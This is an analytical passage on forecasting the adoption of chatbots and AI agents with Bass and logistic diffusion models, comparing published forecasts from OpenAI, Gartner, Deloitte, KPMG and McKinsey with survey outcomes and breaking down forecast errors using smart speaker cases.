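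A similar claim from November 2026 already looks doubtful. In an interview in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in 60 days and that growth was speeding up. But Altman had already announced 1.2 billion five weeks earlier. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that OpenAI was still saying "more than 1.2 billion" in early December. If ChatGPT had kept growing at that rate, 100 million users a month, after Altman's announcement, it would have had about 1.4 billion by then. The three-point logistic curve gives 1.24 billion for that date.

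OpenAI's forecast was too high. It aimed for ChatGPT to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but ChatGPT had between 800 and 900 million around then, so the target was 1.1 to 1.25 times the outcome. The Information reported on 28 July 2026, seven months after the target date, that ChatGPT was still approaching 1 billion.

An outside forecast was far too low. The stock-analysis site Stocklytics expected nearly 350 million people worldwide to use AI apps in 2025 and 952 million by the end of the decade, MediaPost reports. In October 2025, ChatGPT alone, one of the apps Stocklytics named, had more than twice the users forecast for the whole category that year. By August 2026 it had passed the forecast for 2030. OpenAI's error was much smaller and in the other direction, possibly because it knew its own monthly numbers and had plans to meet.

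### How chatbots differ from smart speakers in the Bass model

Unlike a smart speaker, a chatbot needs no new device, has a free version, often comes inside a product people already use, and improves every few months. These differences matter for the model. The table shows how changes in p, q and the ceiling affect penetration. It starts from the averages for past products (p = 0.03 and q = 0.38) and a ceiling of 40%.

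| Change | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 6.0% | 13.2% | 32.5% |
| p ten times higher | 12.0% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| q doubled | 1.7% | 10.8% | 26.4% | 39.6% |
| Ceiling doubled | 2.9% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 65.0% |

Most Americans already own the hardware they need and can often use the software for free, according to EMARKETER's *5 charts showing how marketers are thinking about generative AI*. This mainly raises p, because a curious person can start using a chatbot without waiting for a friend's recommendation or a sale. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months.

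A fast launch can't by itself show that p is high, because new adoptions per year at launch equal p times the ceiling. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) treats this product as a single quantity. In its first two months, ChatGPT gained users at a rate of 600 million a year. That could mean a p of 0.42 with a ceiling of 1.42 billion, or a p of 0.12 with a ceiling of 5 billion. Both values of p are well above the average of 0.03.

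Free access raises p, the rate of adoption without imitation, much more for trying the product than for using it regularly. With a p of 0.42 and a ceiling of 1.42 billion, ChatGPT should have had at least 450 million adopters by November 2023 even without imitation, but it had 100 million weekly users. Many people had presumably tried it and either stopped or used it only occasionally.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of web browsing on home computers, counts a household as an adopter even after it stops using ChatGPT, because its members may have switched to a phone app or a rival chatbot.

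Paying users are another separate population, with a lower adoption ceiling and different timing. According to Epoch AI, 20 million of 500 million users were paying in April 2025, or 4%. By December 2026, according to DoNews, more than 100 million of over 1.2 billion were paying, or about 8%. Total users grew 2.4-fold while paying users grew about fivefold, so a curve fitted to all users would have badly underestimated subscription sales.

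**Placement inside other products.** A person who opens WhatsApp or a search page may meet an assistant without looking for one. In the hazard, this adds a term b that does not depend on earlier adopters:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + b + qF(t)

The term b has the same effect as a higher p, and it can start suddenly when a company adds the assistant to a popular app. Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, reached 1 billion monthly users in 20 months by Meta's count, The News in Data reports, while ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach 1 billion weekly users.

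Bundling also raises the ceiling on adoption by reaching people who would never have sought out a chatbot, but the size of the increase depends on how forecasters define a user. IDC's *Worldwide Consumer GenAI Users Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) counts people who use generative features inside other apps. One of IDC's analysts said in March 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, that "billions" of consumers were already using such features. EMARKETER's June 2026 definition includes Google's conversational AI Mode but excludes the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Two forecasters could therefore report very different penetration for the same population.

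User counts that companies report for bundled products call for extra caution. In May 2026, Google announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini app. The research firm Sensor Tower, which applies the same method to every app, estimated 662 million, according to The News in Data.

Chatbots keep improving, whereas a smart speaker bought in 2018 did much the same things in 2022. A chatbot that becomes able to handle spreadsheets or medical questions is useful to people who had no reason to use it before, which raises the ceiling on adoption. Improvements may also raise q, if satisfied users recommend the chatbot more. The last two rows of the table show how hard it is to tell these two effects apart in the early years. After five years, penetration is 26.4% with q doubled and 26.5% with the ceiling doubled, but after ten years the figures are 40% and 65%.

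A new version doesn't always make a chatbot more appealing, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed. A forecaster who raises the ceiling on adoption with each release therefore has to predict how people will respond to products that don't exist yet, and that prediction has to come from outside the Bass equation.

### Published curve fits and the lack of probabilities

The research group Epoch AI published one of the few forecasts of AI adoption based explicitly on an S-curve. It used data from the corporate card company Ramp on the share of American businesses paying for AI products. That share was approaching 40% in mid-2025, and Epoch projected about 80% by 2028 using what it called a naive sigmoid (S-curve) fit. It is too early to score the forecast, and Epoch gave no prediction interval. The forecast also covers firms that pay for any AI product, so it is weak evidence of how many people use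 chatbots.

Epoch also tested how well older technologies predict ChatGPT's growth. It fitted a trend to how long technologies such as electricity and microwave ovens took to reach a given share of households, then extended the trend to 2022. The trend implied that a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly after just under 2 years, and 30% about six months later. ChatGPT spread about four times as fast as the trend implied, and that gap is too large to be explained by comparing household ownership with individual use.

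The average Bass coefficients do better at first. With a ceiling of 100%, they predict 10% adoption after 2.3 years and 30% after 4.7 years, nearly matching the first date but missing the second by more than two years. Compared with surveys of generative AI as a whole, they are much too slow from the start. They predict 7% after 1.7 years, when Bick and colleagues found that about 40% of working-age Americans had used it. The same averages produced a smart speaker forecast twice as high as the outcome, so no single correction would fix both.

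Like the smart speaker forecasts, the EMARKETER and Stocklytics figures and OpenAI's target came without probabilities. Graphite complains that forecasts of AI overtaking search engines typically cite "our projections" and disclose no method. Graphite declined to give a date itself because growth had varied so much.

Forecasting tournaments ask people for probabilities and score them, so resolved questions on chatbot use would test calibration more directly. The questions would have to specify exactly which users to count and over what period. On 31 July 2026, CTV News reported, OpenAI announced that its models had reached "more than one billion active users" but did not say whether it meant weekly users or ChatGPT alone. Reports say ChatGPT first reached a billion weekly users between 6 August and mid-August, and OpenAI confirmed it only on 8 September. A question asking whether ChatGPT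 would reach a billion users by the end of July could have resolved either way.

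## Forecasts for AI agents and what the data can support

Most forecasts for AI agents concern adoption by companies, not consumers. The best-known come from Gartner and from the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte. Deloitte's forecast for 2025 is the only one whose target date has passed. It was too low if pilots count as adoption, but too high if only agents in regular operation count.

### Gartner's forecasts

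In June, Gartner (2025) made three forecasts about agentic AI, its term for software agents that pursue goals on their own:

- Companies will cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027.
- By 2028, 33% of business software applications will include agentic AI, up from less than 1% in 2024.
- By 2028, agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions, up from none in 2024.

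Two months later, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of business applications would have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. If both forecasts describe the same thing, Gartner raised the share it expected and made the target date two years earlier. The forecasts are compatible if a task-specific agent is easier to build than what Gartner called agentic AI in June, but Gartner didn't explain the difference in either announcement.

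Gartner also changed the wording of its August forecast. Gartner (2025) first gave the date as "by 2026", which could mean the start of that year, and later changed it to "by the end of 2026". According to IT-Online, Gartner first expected "almost every" business application to have an AI assistant by the end of 2025. The revised version changes this to "most". Further down, the revised text gives the share of applications with agents as "up to 40%", so any lower figure would also be correct.

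The end of 2026 is only weeks away, but nobody will be able to score this forecast as worded. A scorer would need a list of business applications, a rule for weighing a product with millions of users against a niche payroll tool, and a test of what counts as an agent. Gartner estimated in June that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies selling agents were real, and that many of the others had relabelled chatbots and older automation tools. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 6.5% of sellers passed Gartner's test. A count based on sellers' labels could be many times higher than one based on Gartner's standard.

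The forecast about work decisions has the same problem in a worse form, because nobody counts how many decisions people make at work.

The forecast of cancelled projects could be scored with a register of projects and a rule for whether pilots that end on schedule count as cancelled. Without such a rule, the forecast may not be very bold. Deloitte's *Autonomous generative AI agents still under development* reports that only 30% of generative AI pilots reach full production. Some of the other 70% may still be running, but if most of them count as cancelled, a cancellation rate above 40% would be normal for this kind of software.

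Gartner attributed the expected cancellations to rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Deloitte's *Agentic AI strategy* repeats the forecast but blames old computer systems that can't support agents. Deloitte repeats the number accurately, unlike retellings of the smart speaker forecast that changed it to "75% of US households", but its explanation would mislead readers about which projects are at risk.

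A high cancellation rate would also say little about adoption. A company that cancels four projects and keeps one is still an adopter.

### Deloitte's forecast for 2025

Deloitte's own forecast, from late 2024, is more precise. Deloitte expected 25% of companies that use generative AI to launch pilots or proofs of concept of agents in 2025, growing to 50% in 2027. It excluded chatbots and "copilots" (assistants that only respond to a person's prompts).

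In its press release, Deloitte replaced launching a pilot with a more demanding step, forecasting that 25% of these companies would "deploy" agents. eWeek's *Deloitte Global’s Predictions Projects 50% Enterprise Adoption Of Generative AI Agents* then reported the shares as growth rates, with deployment rising by 25% in 2025.

Estimates of how many companies have adopted agents depend heavily on the wording. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 30% of organizations were exploring agents, 38% were piloting them, 14% had agents ready to deploy and 11% were using them in production. These shares add up to 93%, so they are probably separate stages, with the remaining 7% doing none of them.

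| Meaning given to the forecast of 25% | Share in Deloitte's survey | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least piloting | 63% | 0.4 |
| Ready to deploy or in production | 25% | 1.0 |
| In production | 11% | 2.3 |

The original forecast was about pilots, and by that measure it was too low. Even if the stages overlap, so that the 38% already includes every company with a pilot, the ratio is only 0.7. The comparison is imperfect because some pilots began before 2025 and the survey wasn't limited to companies using generative AI. Limiting it to those companies would probably raise the share with pilots and make the forecast look even lower.

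The forecast for 2027 may also be too low. In the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 57% of respondents at organizations with yearly revenue over $1 billion and 40% at smaller ones said in May and June 2026 that their employer was at least piloting agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

Companies' plans imply higher adoption. In August and September 2025, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries and found that 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, or by the autumn of 2027. Plans to buy smart speakers were a poor guide to ownership, and managers' expectations about AI have also been unreliable. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce in 2025 was about twice the share who reported a reduction a year later.

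Deloitte published a range for a related quantity, the size of the market for autonomous business software. It expects this market to grow from $8.5 billion in 2026 to between $35 billion and $45 billion in 2030, according to *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026). The top of the range is 1.3 times the bottom, which is narrow for a four-year forecast in a field where errors of a factor of two are common. Deloitte links the spread to how well companies coordinate their agents, so the two ends look more like scenarios than the limits of a prediction interval.

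### Measurements taken in the same weeks

Two surveys ran at nearly the same time in the spring of 2026. The *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, ran from 28 April to 25 May and covered 204 leaders of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The McKinsey survey ran from 4 May to 8 June and had 1,719 respondents worldwide.

| What counts as adoption | KPMG, large US companies | Tinkoff and colleagues, large organizations | Tinkoff and colleagues, smaller organizations |
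|---|---|---|---|
| At least experimenting | | 73% | 59% |
| At least piloting | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Deployed (KPMG) or scaling in at least one function (McKinsey) | 53% | 40% | 22% |
| Coordinating several agents across workflows | 18% | | |

Estimates of adoption among large companies in the same few weeks therefore ranged from 18% to 88%. The two surveys of large companies differ by 31 points even when both define adoption as a pilot. KPMG surveyed only senior leaders in the United States, while McKinsey surveyed people at all levels of seniority in many countries. Leaders may know of more pilots than other staff do, or have more reason to report them.

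The figures fall further for individual business functions. Tinkoff and colleagues found that no more than 12% of respondents worked for an organization that was scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing. A year earlier, McKinsey (2025) reported a maximum of 10%. According to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, 23% were scaling agents somewhere in the business in 2025, and another 39% were experimenting. A company can count toward the 23% even if it uses agents in only one department.

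Adoption figures also depend on which companies are sampled. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) points out that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with revenue above $1 billion, though such organizations make up a far smaller share of all businesses. He compares the survey with a US Census Bureau measure and with card and payment data from Ramp, and warns against reading the three as one series. For AI in general, not just agents, nearly nine in ten McKinsey respondents reported regular use in at least one function, while 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product in September 2026.

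The Ramp figure is so far in line with Epoch AI's forecast that about 80% of these businesses would be paying for AI by 2028. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through roughly 40% in mid-2025 and 55.9% in September 2026, reaches 76% in mid-2028 and 81% at the end of that year.

None of these figures measures how many people use an agent in a typical week. OpenAI's figure of over 35 million weekly users for its agent products covers only its own customers.

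Counting delegated work would require records of what the agents did. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity can measure this in their usage logs, but each company's logs cover only its own customers, who may not be typical. Coding agents sometimes leave a signature on the changes they make to public software, but counting signatures would miss agents that leave none and all work in companies' private code.

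Delegation can grow without affecting Gartner's measure. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Those organizations had delegated substantial work, but their choice did not raise the share of commercial applications that contain an agent.

### Logistic curves through four readings

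KPMG's series for large US companies has enough readings for a simple curve fit. *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reports agent deployment of 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. KPMG's 2026 report gives 55% for the first quarter of 2026 and 53% for the second. The table shows least-squares logistic fits to these four readings with ceilings of 30%, 60% and 90%, treating the surveys as evenly spaced by quarter.

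| | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q4 2026 | Q4 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG's readings | 11% | 42% | 55% | 53% | | |
| Ceiling of 30% | 11% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ceiling of 60% | 13% | 40% | 56% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Ceiling of 90% | 19% | 34% | 51% | 60% | 73% | 89% |

Deployment has already passed 30%, which rules out that ceiling for this measure. It would still be possible for a stricter measure, such as the share of companies scaling agents in their IT departments. The other two curves differ by one percentage point in the second quarter of 2026, 13 points by the end of that year and 29 points by the end of 2028.

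The curve with a 60% ceiling fits better than the one with a 90% ceiling, with a typical error of 3 points compared with 7. When the ceiling is also estimated from the data, the best fit is about 55%. That is close to the latest readings, where diffusion models fitted to early data tend to put the ceiling.

These are weak grounds for choosing the lower ceiling. The latest reading, from 204 respondents, has a margin of error of about 7 points, and KPMG's survey from the fourth quarter of 2025 had only 130 respondents. The fit omits that survey and the one from the second quarter of 2025, and adding either could change the fit.

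A later figure may already exceed the 60% ceiling. In October 2026, Blake reported a KPMG finding that 62% of large enterprises were deploying agents. If this figure belongs to the same series, it lies between the two curves, which give 59% and 67% for the third quarter. But it may come from KPMG's separate global survey, which had already reached 59% by March. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reported that 32% of companies were deploying and scaling agents and another 27% were coordinating several.

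A pause in adoption can mislead forecasters, as it did with companies' use of AI in general. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of companies using AI rose from 47% in 2018 to 58% in 2019, then stayed between 50% and 56% from 2020 to 2023. A logistic curve fitted in 2023 would have put the ceiling in the fifties. Generative AI then spread through companies, and the share reached 88% in 2025. McKinsey changed its definition of use during these years, but the change is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 30 points. Agents could also stall at half of large companies, then start spreading again when a much better version appears.

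### A worked interval forecast

A forecaster can still give a range for 2028 without knowing the ceiling. Most of the five steps in the example below depend on judgement.

The forecast is for the share of respondents in a mid-2028 McKinsey survey who report scaling agents in at least one function, counting only respondents from organizations with revenue over $1 billion. That share was 27% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues define an agent as a system built on a foundation model that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself, so the forecast can be scored if McKinsey keeps the question. The choice of quantity is a judgement, and a different one would give a different range.

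Two earlier changes in McKinsey's surveys serve as analogues, one for slow growth and one for fast. The share of respondents whose organizations were scaling AI of any kind across the business rose from 38% to 44% in the year to mid-2026. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the logistic growth rate k is 0.25 a year. Use of AI in at least one function rose from 55% in 2023 to 88% in 2025, which gives a k of 0.90 a year with the same ceiling. The choice of these two cases is a judgment, even though the growth rates are calculated from survey data.

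**Set a range of ceilings.** The example uses 50%, 70% and 90%, with equal weight. No data support these over other values above 40%. Starting each curve at 40% in mid-2026 and running it for two years gives these shares for mid-2028:

| Ceiling | Slow growth (k = 0.25) | Fast growth (k = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 48% |
| 70% | 48% | 62% |
| 90% | 51% | 75% |

The rise from 27% to 40% implies a growth rate k between 0.62 and 1.23, depending on the ceiling, so the faster growth rate gets two-thirds of the weight. The median forecast is then 51%, with an 80% interval from 43% to 75%. Weighting the two growth rates equally would not change the interval.

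**Allowing for failure.** Every curve in the table rises from 40%, so the range so far excludes any decline. Companies might abandon agents because of costs, a serious accident or new rules, or replace them with something they call by another name. In the example, this has a 15% chance of happening, and the share is then equally likely to end up anywhere between 10% and 40%. Both the probability and the range are guesses. Gartner's forecast of cancellations doesn't provide a basis for either, because it covers projects, not whole companies giving up on agents.

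**Past errors determine how much to widen the range.** In the test on 120 technologies, the best widening factor for forecasts made halfway to the ceiling was 1.73 above the median and its square root, 1.32, below. A share can't exceed 100%, so the example applies these factors to the log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share. The top of the range is 1.03 above the median in log-odds, and multiplying by 1.73 makes this 1.78, or a share of 86%. Using 1.32 below the median lowers the bottom of the range from 43% to 41%. The widening applies only to outcomes in which the product doesn't fail, because the test included no failed products.

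Combining the widened range with the 15% chance of failure gives a median of 49% and an 80% interval from about 30% to 85%. (The calculation treats each half of the widened range as half of a normal curve in log-odds.)

The lower end depends heavily on the guess about failure:

| Chance of failure | 80% interval for mid-2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% to 86% |
| 15% | 30% to 85% |
| 30% | 20% to 82% |

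Only the starting share, the two growth rates and the widening factor come from data. The widening factor is a doubtful fit because it comes from industrial and household technologies observed over decades, with curves set in a different way. The interval therefore has no record of containing 80% of outcomes. Unlike with a single number, someone who disagrees with the 15% or the ceilings can change them and see how the interval changes.

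### A model based on reliability and embedding

Some researchers have proposed replacing the Bass curve for agents altogether. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, split use into a part driven by novelty, which fades, and a part driven by usefulness, which grows:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

A(t) is the level of use at time t, N₀ is the initial use from novelty, and α is the rate at which it fades. U is the ceiling on use that comes from usefulness, and β is the rate at which that use approaches the ceiling. The second term has the same form as the Bass model without imitation. Unlike the Bass model, the sum can fall before it rises, which happens when α is larger than β and the initial rate of loss, αN₀, exceeds the initial rate of gain, βU.

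Delegating a task to a more reliable agent is more valuable because the agent saves more time and causes fewer damaging failures. More tasks are therefore worth delegating, which raises both U and β. Embedding an agent in software that people already use also raises β, because they don't have to switch between programs.

The framework also has a threshold for choosing an agent over a chatbot. The agent is worth using if

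R_agent ≥ R_chat + K/C

where R is the chance of success, K the agent's extra cost in time and interruptions per task, and C the average cost of a failure. In Alpay and Alpay's simulated example, the chatbot succeeds 60% of the time and the agent 80%, with K = 0.4 and C = 1. The threshold is then 100%, so even an agent that succeeds far more often than the chatbot isn't worth its extra cost.

They do compare the model with company data, including 18 months of weekly use of a document analysis tool among 1,200 workers at a large American company. Their curve has a typical error of 0.41 on this data set, compared with 1.84 for the Bass model and 1.76 for the logistic curve. But they fitted all the curves to the whole period and made no forecasts. The comparison also favours their model because weekly use fell for a time, while the Bass and logistic curves describe cumulative adoption and can't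 fall.

Their published estimates don't match their account of the dip, either. They place the low point at 18.3 weeks. Putting their values (N₀ = 22.5, α = 0.045, U = 33.2 and β = 0.028) into their own formula,

t* = ln(αN₀ / (βU)) / (α − β)

gives 5.0 weeks. The curve with those values falls only from 22.5 to 22.3 before it recovers, and by week 18 it is above its starting level. The company changed the tool from a separate chat window to an embedded feature after six months and to an agent after twelve, so a change in the product could also explain some of the pattern.

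The evidence on embedding is better because it comes from a randomized experiment. Alpay and Alpay report that 850 users received a tool with low, medium or high integration into their existing software for 12 weeks. The estimated β was 0.120 per week for low integration, 0.182 for medium and 0.238 for high. The useful part of adoption takes 5.8 weeks to reach half of its ceiling at the lowest value and 2.9 weeks at the highest. If the result holds elsewhere, a forecaster should expect faster adoption of agents inside familiar programs. However, the paper doesn't include the company data, and a speed measured over weeks inside one organization is weak evidence of how many organizations will adopt.

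### A network model with booms and busts

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, model technologies instead of users. Each technology grows along a logistic curve, but its ceiling can rise:

- growth of technology i: dyᵢ/dt = r·yᵢ(1 − yᵢ/uᵢ)
- growth of its ceiling: duᵢ/dt = σ × (sum of yₖ over related technologies − yᵢ), or zero if that is negative

Here yᵢ is the technology's level of development, production or demand, uᵢ is its ceiling, r is the growth rate and σ measures how strongly related technologies raise the ceiling. For agents, these might include cheaper chips and better language models. Because the ceiling can move, growth can resume after a plateau, as it did for companies' use of AI after 2023.

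A separate set of equations for supply, demand and investment produces booms and busts. High demand attracts investment, which increases supply. The extra supply satisfies demand, investment falls, and supply shrinks until demand recovers. When Roman and Bertolotti combine this cycle with the network, strong investment or strong links between technologies can produce chaotic swings, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. If adoption of agents followed such a path, measuring current adoption more precisely would barely improve a forecast several years ahead.

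Nobody has shown that diffusion models forecast the adoption of AI agents well. Roman and Bertolotti call their study theoretical. They compare their model's patterns with data on computer chips, language models and sales of non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership that people traded heavily in 2021), but not with data on the adoption of agents. Reproducing a past boom and bust is much easier than predicting one, because the researcher can choose the settings after seeing the pattern. The model is more useful as a reason to include a decline in the forecast than for estimating how likely that decline is.

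### One adopter, many agents

Both the Bass model and the worked forecast count each adopter once, whether a person or a company. This works well for refrigerators and fairly well for smart speakers, but badly for agents, because one user can run hundreds of copies at the same time and the number can change from day to day.

KPMG's surveys suggest that counting adopters may already miss most of the change in how companies use agents. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share of large US companies that had deployed agents fell from 55% to 53%, but the share coordinating several agents across workflows rose from 9% to 18%. Some of the increase may be reclassification, since the stages KPMG lists for the first quarter add up to 48% rather than 55%. A Bass curve fitted to the deployment share would still show a market that had stopped growing.

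As with voice shopping, the total is a product:

agent work = m × F(t) × c(t) × w(t)

m × F(t) is the number of companies that have adopted agents, c(t) the average number of copies each one runs, and w(t) the number of tasks each copy completes. Suppose 50 companies run 10 copies each, and a year later 53 companies run 100 each. The number of adopters has grown by 6%, while the number of copies has risen from 500 to 5,300. In logarithms, new adopters account for about 2% of that growth.

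The number of copies of an agent has no natural limit such as the number of households. It depends on how many tasks are worth doing at the current price. Blake cites a McKinsey estimate that work by agents takes 5 to 30 times as much computing as chatbot queries, and about 20% of respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI. If the price per task halved, a company with a fixed budget could run twice as many tasks, so usage could grow without any new adopters.

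Imitation also works differently for agents. Running a hundred more copies of an agent in one company doesn't lead a hundred more people to recommend it. A single manager can start or stop all of them, and an agent can start more copies of itself without anyone making a new decision.

Large users can also change the number of agents abruptly, whereas Bass forecasts are smooth because they average over millions of buyers. If ten companies ran half of all agents in equal numbers and one left, the total would fall by 5% at once. Forecasts of the amount of agent work should therefore have wider intervals than forecasts of the number of adopters, even if both use the same adoption curve.

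The Bass model is still usable for a narrower quantity, such as the number of people who have ever delegated a task to an agent, because each person counts once, the total can only rise, and people can learn about agents from each other. Forecasting the amount of work delegated to agents also requires a model of use per adopter, and good data for that will be hard to find. Computing use is easy to record but also easy to inflate. KPMG asked leaders about "token-maxxing" schemes, which reward staff for consuming as many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) as possible. Completed tasks would be a better unit, but only if they were adjusted for size, because otherwise correcting a typing error would count as much as rewriting a whole program.

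## Which errors are largest and whether extended models reduce them

In the smart speaker forecasts, setting the ceiling on adoption too high caused more of the error than getting the speed wrong, although the wrong speed may have led to the wrong ceiling. Extensions of the Bass model can account for prices, new product generations and people who stop using a product, but they mostly change the timing of adoption or the meaning of the parameters. There is little evidence that they forecast unseen data better than the basic model.

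### The size of each error

The table gives one case for each source of error. The sizes can't be meaningfully added together because they come from different forecasts and several of them overlap.

| Source of error | Case | Size | Separable from other errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear quantity | Deloitte's forecast of 25% for AI agents in 2025 | 0.4 to 2.3 times the outcome, depending on what counts as adoption | Yes, because every outcome comes from one survey |
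| Wrong ceiling | Bass curve for US smart speaker ownership in January 2025 | 45 to 54 points too high | Partly, because the assumed speed affects the estimated ceiling |
| Wrong speed | The same Bass curve | 6 to 15 points too low | Partly, for the same reason |
| Poor analogue | Smartphones instead of tablets as the analogue for smart speakers | 42 points | No, because the analogue sets both speed and ceiling |
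| Changed product | Companies' use of AI, which stalled in the fifties and then reached 88% | More than 30 points | No, because it looks like a ceiling that was too low |
| Ownership taken for use | Counting every US smart speaker user in 2020 as a voice shopper | 3.8 times the estimated number of shoppers | Yes |
| Misquotation | Gartner's forecast, retold as 75% of US households | 2.3 times the outcome, when the original was 0.3 to 0.5 times | Yes, by reading the original |

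Smart speaker forecasts began with unclear quantities, because sources disagreed on how many Americans had a speaker in 2018. PhoneArena reported an NPR and Edison figure of 21% of adults. Forrester's *Voice Technology Is The Key To Faster Smart Home Adoption* estimates 23% of households, Loup Ventures estimated 28%, and PhoneArena's *Yet another report shows smart speakers dominating the US consumer tech market* gives 31% of homes. Even within the NPR and Edison survey, the number of owners rose by 36% in 2018 while the number of speakers rose by 78%, so an analyst who mistook speakers for owners would have estimated more than twice the growth in ownership.

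The figure for voice shopping comes from Marketing Dive (2020), which reported eMarketer's estimates of 83.1 million smart speaker users and 21.6 million buyers. eMarketer had cut its forecast of users by less than 2% but its forecast of buyers by 8%. eMarketer's *Purchases Via Smart Speakers Are Not Taking Off* explains that many owners don't realize some features need extra steps, so they stick to direct commands such as playing music.

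One misquotation was far larger than Gartner's. Juniper forecast that Americans would have 870 million devices with a voice assistant by 2022, according to Digital TV News. IAB (2018), a trade body for online advertising, printed "over 870 Billion", or about 2,600 per American.

The effect of changes to a product is harder to measure. In January, eMarketer (2026) defined a smart speaker as a standalone device with a voice assistant. By May, the definition in eMarketer's *Smart Speaker Users* (2026) explicitly included devices whose assistant had been enhanced or replaced by AI. The same series therefore spans a major change in what the product can do. TechInsights' *From Slowdown to Surge* predicted that better voice AI would encourage people to replace their speakers and that the market would grow again from 2025. In May 2026, TechInsights instead expected shipments to fall by 6% that year.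 It attributed the fall partly to the economy, slow innovation and competition from phones, so the error in judging the AI upgrade can't be isolated.

### Replacing the ceiling and then the speed

Loup published no ceiling or coefficients with its forecast of 75% ownership by 2025. A Bass curve with average coefficients, fitted to Edison's January 2019 reading, also reaches 75% in January 2025, with a ceiling of 91%. That curve shows how much each parameter contributes to the error.

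The observed values come from the Bass fit that includes the Echo's launch and uses data up to 2026. The table shows the January 2025 forecast for each combination.

| | Ceiling of 91% | Ceiling of 36.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | 75% | 30% |
| Observed speed (p = 0.12, q = 0.54) | 90% | 36% |

Edison Research found 35%, so the original curve was 40 points too high, mostly because of its ceiling. Replacing the ceiling lowers the forecast to 30%, which is 5 points too low. Replacing the speed as well raises it to 36%, within a point of the outcome.

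Correcting the speed before the ceiling makes the forecast worse. The forecast rises to 90%, and its error grows from 40 percentage points to 55, because the slow speed had partly offset a ceiling that was too high.

However, the slow speed also caused the error in the ceiling, because the 91% figure came from assuming that only 25% of eventual owners had a speaker by January 2019. The observed coefficients put that share at 73%, which, combined with Edison's reading for that month, implies a ceiling of 31%. The forecast for 2025 would then have been 31%, only 4 points too low. When a forecaster estimates the ceiling from early adoption, an error in the speed therefore causes an error in the ceiling. The two errors are separate only if the ceiling comes from another source, such as a survey of buying intentions.

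Loup's own figures also suggest that the ceiling was a source of the forecast's error. *Loup Ventures Says 75% of U.S. Households Will Have Smart Speakers* gives the forecast's starting point as 28% of households at the end of 2018. A logistic curve with a 90% ceiling can rise from there to 75% in six years. It reaches 36% after one year, close to the third of households that radioinfo reported as Loup's forecast for the end of 2019. Lowering only the ceiling, to 36.3%, reduces the six-year forecast from 75% to 35%.

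The observed values come from a fit that already included the outcome, so the close match is not evidence that the Bass model could have forecast it.

### Adding price and advertising

The generalised Bass model multiplies the hazard by a term for marketing:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = (p + qF(t)) · x(t)

Lilien and colleagues give this term as

x(t) = 1 + α · (P(t) − P(t−1)) / P(t−1) + β · max(0, (A(t) − A(t−1)) / A(t−1))

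P(t) is the price and A(t) is spending on advertising. α is negative if lower prices speed up adoption. The model includes increases in advertising but not cuts.

Suppose α is −2, the price falls by 20% a year and advertising stays the same. Then x(t) is 1.4 every year, so adoption runs 1.4 times as fast. For an average product with a ceiling of 40%, penetration after five years is 22% instead of 13%. After fifteen years it is only 40% instead of 39%, because x(t) changes the speed of adoption but not the ceiling. Forrester attributed the rapid adoption of smart speakers partly to cheap devices, which started at $49.99. Forecasters could have included those prices in the generalised model, but it would not have predicted that ownership would level off below 40%. Lilien and colleagues describe a separate extension in which the ceiling depends on price.

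The example also shows why price often adds little. When x(t) is constant, the model is an ordinary Bass model with p and q multiplied by 1.4, so a forecaster who fits the ordinary model gets the same curve without knowing the price. Price can improve the fit only when it changes unevenly. *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (Bass, Krishnan and Jain, 1994) makes this kind of argument, with the ordinary model as a special case of the generalised one.

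A model that fits past data better may not forecast better. *The role of prices in models of innovation diffusion* (Fildes and Bottomley, 1998) compared the forecasts of models with and without prices. Including price rarely improved the forecasts when the data series were short and the horizons long, as is usual for a new product.

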